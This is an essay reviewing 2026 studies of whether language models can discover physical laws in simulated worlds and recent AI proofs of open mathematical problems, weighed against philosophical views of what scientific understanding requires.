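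One of these worlds has a "screened" force, which fades exponentially at long range. An explanation gets full marks if it identifies the screening, gives roughly the distance over which it sets in, and correctly describes what the two adjustable properties of the particles do. An explanation that identifies the screening but gets a detail wrong scores 7 to 9, and one that describes an attractive force without screening scores at most 6.

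DeepSeek-R1, an older model, proposed that the force in this world is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5, and the judge gave it 3. This law is within about 20% of the true force at distances of 1 and 2 but about 15 times too strong at a distance of 10, as calculated from the standard formula for a screened force in two dimensions. It would therefore give good answers to what-if questions about nearby particles but very bad answers about distant ones.

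Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the eleven models. It passed 26% of the time on a single attempt, and it passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% of the time on a single attempt and passed 8 worlds, while no other model passed more than two worlds. The count of worlds passed is a generous measure, since a world counts even if four of the five attempts failed.

The strongest models failed mainly in worlds with hidden structure, such as three kinds of particle that look alike, invisible matter or extra dimensions. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to poor experiments. They compare two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the world with the reversing force. In one, Claude noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, measured over longer times, and found the reversal. In the other, it saw a force that seemed to weaken with distance and ran shorter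 and shorter experiments, which were too short to reveal the slow reversal. After five rounds it confidently submitted the wrong law. The first attempt shows that Claude was able to find the right law, but its success depended on an early choice about when to measure.

Wiemann and colleagues also conclude that GPT-5.5 tends to fit the data without revising its picture of the world. Its predictions were more accurate than Claude's (a normalised error of 0.002 against 0.01), while its explanations scored slightly lower (0.59 against 0.61), a difference too small to mean much. Better evidence is that with more than four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions continued to improve but its explanations did not, whereas both improved for Claude. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they gave Gemini 3.7 Flash their record of hypotheses. Its prediction error fell tenfold and it passed more worlds,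 but its average explanation score went from 0.54 to 0.51.

Some of the gap may come from the rubrics. In one world, Qwen3.5-397B gave an inverse-square force law, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge scored it 5 out of 10 because it did not recognise a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the equation that normally relates a field to its source. In two dimensions, one version of that generalised equation produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/2π, or about 0.159. The constant fitted to Qwen's law was 0.17. The model probably had the right force law and lost marks for not naming the equation behind it. A physicist might reasonably want that equation too, but finding the force law is still different from blindly fitting a curve.

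### Published laws with something added

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) draws its problems from current research instead of textbook physics. The 118 problems span six disciplines, and each has real data and at least one published formula. In the "real" half, a model gets the data and tries to find a better formula. In the "parallel" half, the researchers add new terms to a published formula, simulate a world that follows the new formula, and let the model query that world.

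Huang and colleagues first checked which formulas the fourteen models could recall. Each model saw only a description of the input and output variables and made five attempts to write the formula. They counted the formula as recalled if at least three attempts matched the best published one. All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 problems, which they call Canon. None recalled it for 46, which they call Moat, and they call the other 61 Mid.

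One of the parallel problems concerns the Beer–Lambert law, which chemists use to work out how concentrated a solution is from how much light it absorbs:

A = εlc

Here A is the absorbance, l the length of the light's path through the solution, c the concentration and ε a constant for the substance. All fourteen models recovered this law from their experiments, but none recovered the full hidden law, which has additional structure. A model that recognises a familiar pattern in the data and stops looking would be expected to produce this result. But the simulator also adds noise, and Huang and colleagues set its level by the strength of the whole law, so a new term with a small effect could be hard for anyone to find.

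On average, the models recovered the published form in 92% of Canon problems and 61% of Moat problems, so memory clearly helped. They recovered the full hidden law in 12% to 13% of problems in every tier. This means models that had found the published part went on to find the rest about 13% of the time when the formula was famous and about 20% of the time when nobody could recall it. Knowing the formula may have made them stop too early. But there are only 11 Canon problems, and what the researchers added to those may have been harder to detect.

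GPT-6, the strongest model, did far better than the average, recovering the full law in 42% of all problems and 39% of Moat problems. The second figure is hard to explain as retrieval, because GPT-6 could not recall even the published part of those laws, and the rest had never been published.

On the real data, a formula's predictive accuracy was barely related to its scientific validity. Huang and colleagues graded validity separately, using constraints from the literature, such as how a quantity must behave at extreme values. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also more valid in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties as half. If the two measures were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

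The weaker models were worse at recognising a good formula than at finding one. They had often written better formulas than the ones they submitted, and several had produced one about as accurate as the leading models' best but submitted another. When GPT-5.4-mini picked among five of its own finished answers, 60% of its picks were worse than another of the five on either accuracy or validity and no better on the other measure.

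### Laws published after training

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on classical laws and on laws from 23 papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' training had ended. Every law appeared in its original form and in an altered form with consistent units, so the two tasks differed only in whether the familiar law was true.

GPT-6 Astra, the best model, chose its own experiments and stated the exact altered law in 16.7% of its attempts at the recent laws and 1.7% of its attempts at the classical laws. Memory of the original classical laws seems to have interfered, since every model has learned them well. But the researchers altered the two sets in different ways, so the classical set may just have been harder.

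GPT-6 Astra's explanations nevertheless scored 0.99 out of 1 for the recent laws and 0.89 for the classical ones, though the model graded them itself. Zhao and colleagues take such results as a warning that a good explanation can accompany a wrong law. An explanation could meet the rubric without containing the exact equation, because it was judged on whether it correctly described how the inputs affect the output, drew a valid comparison and stayed within the evidence.

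The strongest models tended instead to submit a polynomial that fitted the data. A polynomial can approximate almost any smooth curve over a limited range. For example, θ − θ³/6 stays within 1% of sin θ up to one radian, but at π radians it gives about −2.03, where the sine is 0. Someone with only the polynomial can answer what-if questions within the range of the data but has no reason to expect the true curve to repeat. Zhao and colleagues observe that physicists have more often made discoveries by starting from a physical idea.

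### Noticing that something is odd

All these researchers told the model that there was a law to find. Another October study, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differed from the real one, but the researchers didn't tell the models this. The models could push and throw things and build their own instruments.

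In one scene, a force drives a red ball steadily north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly pauses the force. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball start to move while it was preparing a different experiment. It dropped its plan, measured the delay, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash also saw the ball restart but continued with its planned tests.

GPT-6 Astra also designed an experiment to distinguish between two explanations. In another scene, a red ball and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided. Either the balls exchange colours, or each one flips between red and blue. The model's test was to collide two red balls, which would both stay red if they exchanged colours but both turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, so the balls were exchanging colours.

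A discovery counted only if the model identified the altered law correctly and supported it with its own experiments. Overall, GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law almost as often as GPT-6 Astra (16.7% of runs versus 19.0%), but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. An OpenAI model was the judge, and the two OpenAI models got the highest marks for evidence, so part of the difference may reflect bias in the judging.

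When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might differ and gave it a clue about each scene, its rate rose to 28.6%. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. In the one scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of the models' reports because they described laws that didn't exist or gave unsupported explanations. For example, DeepSeek Flash attributed a ball's longer roll on a grey floor tile to low friction, but the ball had already been moving before the push.

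### Open problems that models solved

In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model settled a question that nobody knew the answer to, unlike questions about invented worlds, whose designers know the answers. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026).

A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes one unit, the number of pairs approaches 8n. Larger grids allow numbers that are sums of squares in more ways, and the count grows slightly faster than n:

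n^(1 + C / log log n)

As n increases, the exponent falls back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1. The OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ, and Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid is based on the number system made up of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. These numbers factor into primes much as ordinary whole numbers do. The model replaced this system with more complicated ones that have richer symmetries. Number theorists already knew the theory needed to show that such systems exist, but nobody had expected it to be relevant to distances between points.

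In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes. They were surpassed on 6 October, when OpenAI released 372 results at once, and more results followed in November. One result concerned how fast a computer can multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Unlike the unit distance problem, this question could not be settled by an example. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and researchers had been looking for the lowest possible exponent since the late 1960s. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, which required showing that no method can have a lower exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had never expected a proof of any lower limit above 2 to be much easier than settling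 whether P equals NP.

Another of the November proofs concerns quantum computers. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. If the result varies substantially, they proposed, then some bit must have a fair amount of influence, which means roughly that flipping it changes the result by a fair amount on average. The minimum influence depends only on the polynomial's degree, not on the number of bits. The average of a million bits is consistent with the conjecture because, although no bit has much influence, the result is also nearly always close to 0.5.

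InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that a system run by the research company Physical Superintelligence and built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved the conjecture on the third day. Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, accepted the proof.

### Proof and explanation

A proof shows that something is true, but it may not show why. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One can prove this by checking that the formula works for 1, and that if it works for one number, it also works for the next. But this gives little idea of where the formula comes from. One can also write the numbers in a row and again in reverse underneath. Each of the n columns then adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. Someone who understands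 this can also add up the numbers from 5 to 50, or the first hundred odd numbers, without learning a new formula.

On Hempel's account, the two proofs would be equally good because both are valid deductions. Kitcher would prefer the pairing argument because it covers more sums with one pattern, and one can extend Woodward's test to it by asking what changes when the sum changes. None of these standards came from mathematics, and mathematical facts have no causes, so the 2026 proofs are only indirect evidence about explanations of pendulums.

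The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows that an explanation can be found before the proof it depends on. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Aaronson and Ambainis had already worked out what would follow if certain low-degree polynomials always had an influential bit. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is such a polynomial if the algorithm reads its input only a few times. An ordinary computer could therefore look up the most influential bit, then the next, until little is left to vary, and so estimate the answer for most inputs without vastly more reading. This is a good explanation of why quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson and Ambainis wrote it in 2009, but nobody could prove its premise until the AI system did. The AI system's proof made their explanation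 secure, and itself explains why an influential bit must exist.

For the unit distance problem, the model's proof contributed more of the explanation. In a companion paper, the mathematician Thomas Bloom asked whether the result had taught people something about discrete geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful for such questions than anyone had suspected. A person who follows the argument learns that other number systems supply more unit distances than sums of two squares can, which is why the square grid is not the best arrangement. OpenAI itself says that the companion paper, written by outside mathematicians, gives a much richer picture than the model's solution alone, so those mathematicians deserve some of the credit for the explanation.

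Other proofs have been much harder to learn from. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on this conjecture for much of her career. She complained that the proof was unclear and named earlier results without discussing them, and said it felt like the work of someone "on psychedelics". Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that she was giving a talk on it by the end of the month.

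The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, which says where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a general form of it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Lean code as 17.4 million lines, which would take about 600 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Formal code spells out many steps that a mathematician would skip, so a readable argument may be far shorter, but the code alone shows a person only that the hypothesis is true.

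Specialists are still working through the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. InternetUA reports that one mathematician has made an additional check of it, and that four researchers who had earlier proved a special case are studying it and preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians. If they succeed, this will come close to the test that Krenn and colleagues proposed, in which a machine passes its understanding on to an expert. However, the experts will have done much of the work themselves, and people can also learn from things that understand nothing, such as fossils. Unlike a fossil, the proof is an argument, and the system had to produce one in which every step holds.

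### How the three views read the proofs

On the ability view, these proofs are about the best possible evidence that a model can draw correct inferences. But Barman and colleagues would also want to know whether the model can say why its argument works and what would happen under other conditions. An examiner could ask whether the unit distance construction carries over to three dimensions, or what goes wrong in the Aaronson–Ambainis proof if the inputs are not random. A mathematician who had proved either result could usually say something sensible about such questions. The announcements don't show how well the models would do, though it would be easy to ask them.

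A system that finds a proof in three days has to be very good at choosing what to try, even if it keeps trying until a checker accepts something. For a mathematician, that skill is a large part of understanding a subject. A program that produced every possible text in order would eventually reach a proof of any provable statement without understanding it, but with 100 symbols there are 10^2000 texts only 1,000 characters long, far too many to search. The same reasoning ruled out the look-up table. Trial and error with a checker is an even less likely explanation for the unit distance proof, because according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI the model didn't use Lean. However, OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and this was the success it announced, so we can't tell from this result how often the model fails.

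Proponents of the retrieval view have to give up its simplest form, in which a model returns explanations that people wrote. Kambhampati's version, in which models stitch together familiar steps, is still consistent with the unit distance proof because specialists already knew the number theory it used. His version can also be tested. In Quanta Magazine, he attributes the models' steady improvement in mathematics and coding to programs that can check the answers, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. If he is right, models should be noticeably worse at research in which nobody can check the result automatically.

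Melanie Mitchell takes a position between the two in the same article. She compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, whose predictions rest on associations that nobody has worked out. People can use such a system without knowing how it gets its answers, but she also wants it to get the right answer "for the right reason", because that makes it trustworthy on the next problem. This matters less for a checked proof, because the written proof gives good reasons for its conclusion however the model produced it.

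Defenders of the internal-structure view can accept every proof and still withhold judgement about whether the models understand, because outsiders can't inspect the unreleased models that produced the proofs. Impressive output has misled before, when the transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without anything like Newton's law inside it. But a proof is much harder to get right by accident than a prediction, because a single false step invalidates it. A wrong law can still predict well, as the force that falls with distance to the power 1.5 did for nearby particles. To produce a correct proof, the network must be able to keep a long chain of dependent claims consistent. It could still represent number fields in a way no mathematician would recognise, and the written proof might not resemble the process that led to it.

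### Deciding when an answer is right

The invented worlds offer a rough test of Kambhampati's prediction. A model in these worlds can see how well its law fits its measurements, but it isn't told whether the law is right, so it has to judge when it has tested enough. Even the best models were unreliable at this. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only about a quarter of its single attempts in DiscoverPhysics, and eleven of the twelve models in the simulated room never found a correct law that their own experiments supported.

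This agrees with Kambhampati's prediction, and so do some of the models' failures. Claude Opus 4.7 settled on a law before looking at longer times, and GPT-5.4-mini passed over better formulas that it had written itself. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents in eight scientific fields that found they ignored evidence in 68% of their runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

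Retrieval isn't the only explanation. Starting from a familiar idea is often sensible, and the unit distance proof did it brilliantly. A model that submits its answer too early may be able to improve it but not be in the habit of doing so, perhaps because it rarely had to decide during training whether a piece of research was finished. EpiCompass made small models noticeably better by having them re-examine evidence they already had, so they must have been able to use it. Wiemann and colleagues think reinforcement learning could raise the scores in DiscoverPhysics, since the better models passed many more worlds in five attempts than in one, but they caution that the gains might not carry over to science in general. Kambhampati could accept that training could raise the scores, because a simulated world gives developers a clear signal to train on.

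The two kinds of work also differ in whether the models were given a problem to solve. Erdős had already asked about unit distances, and Aaronson and Ambainis had already explained what would follow from their conjecture, so before models solved these problems, it was clear what a solution would look like and that mathematicians would care about it. The models in the simulated room first had to notice that there was anything to explain. GPT-6 Astra found the hidden law in 28.6% of its runs with a clue about where to look, and in 16.7% without one.
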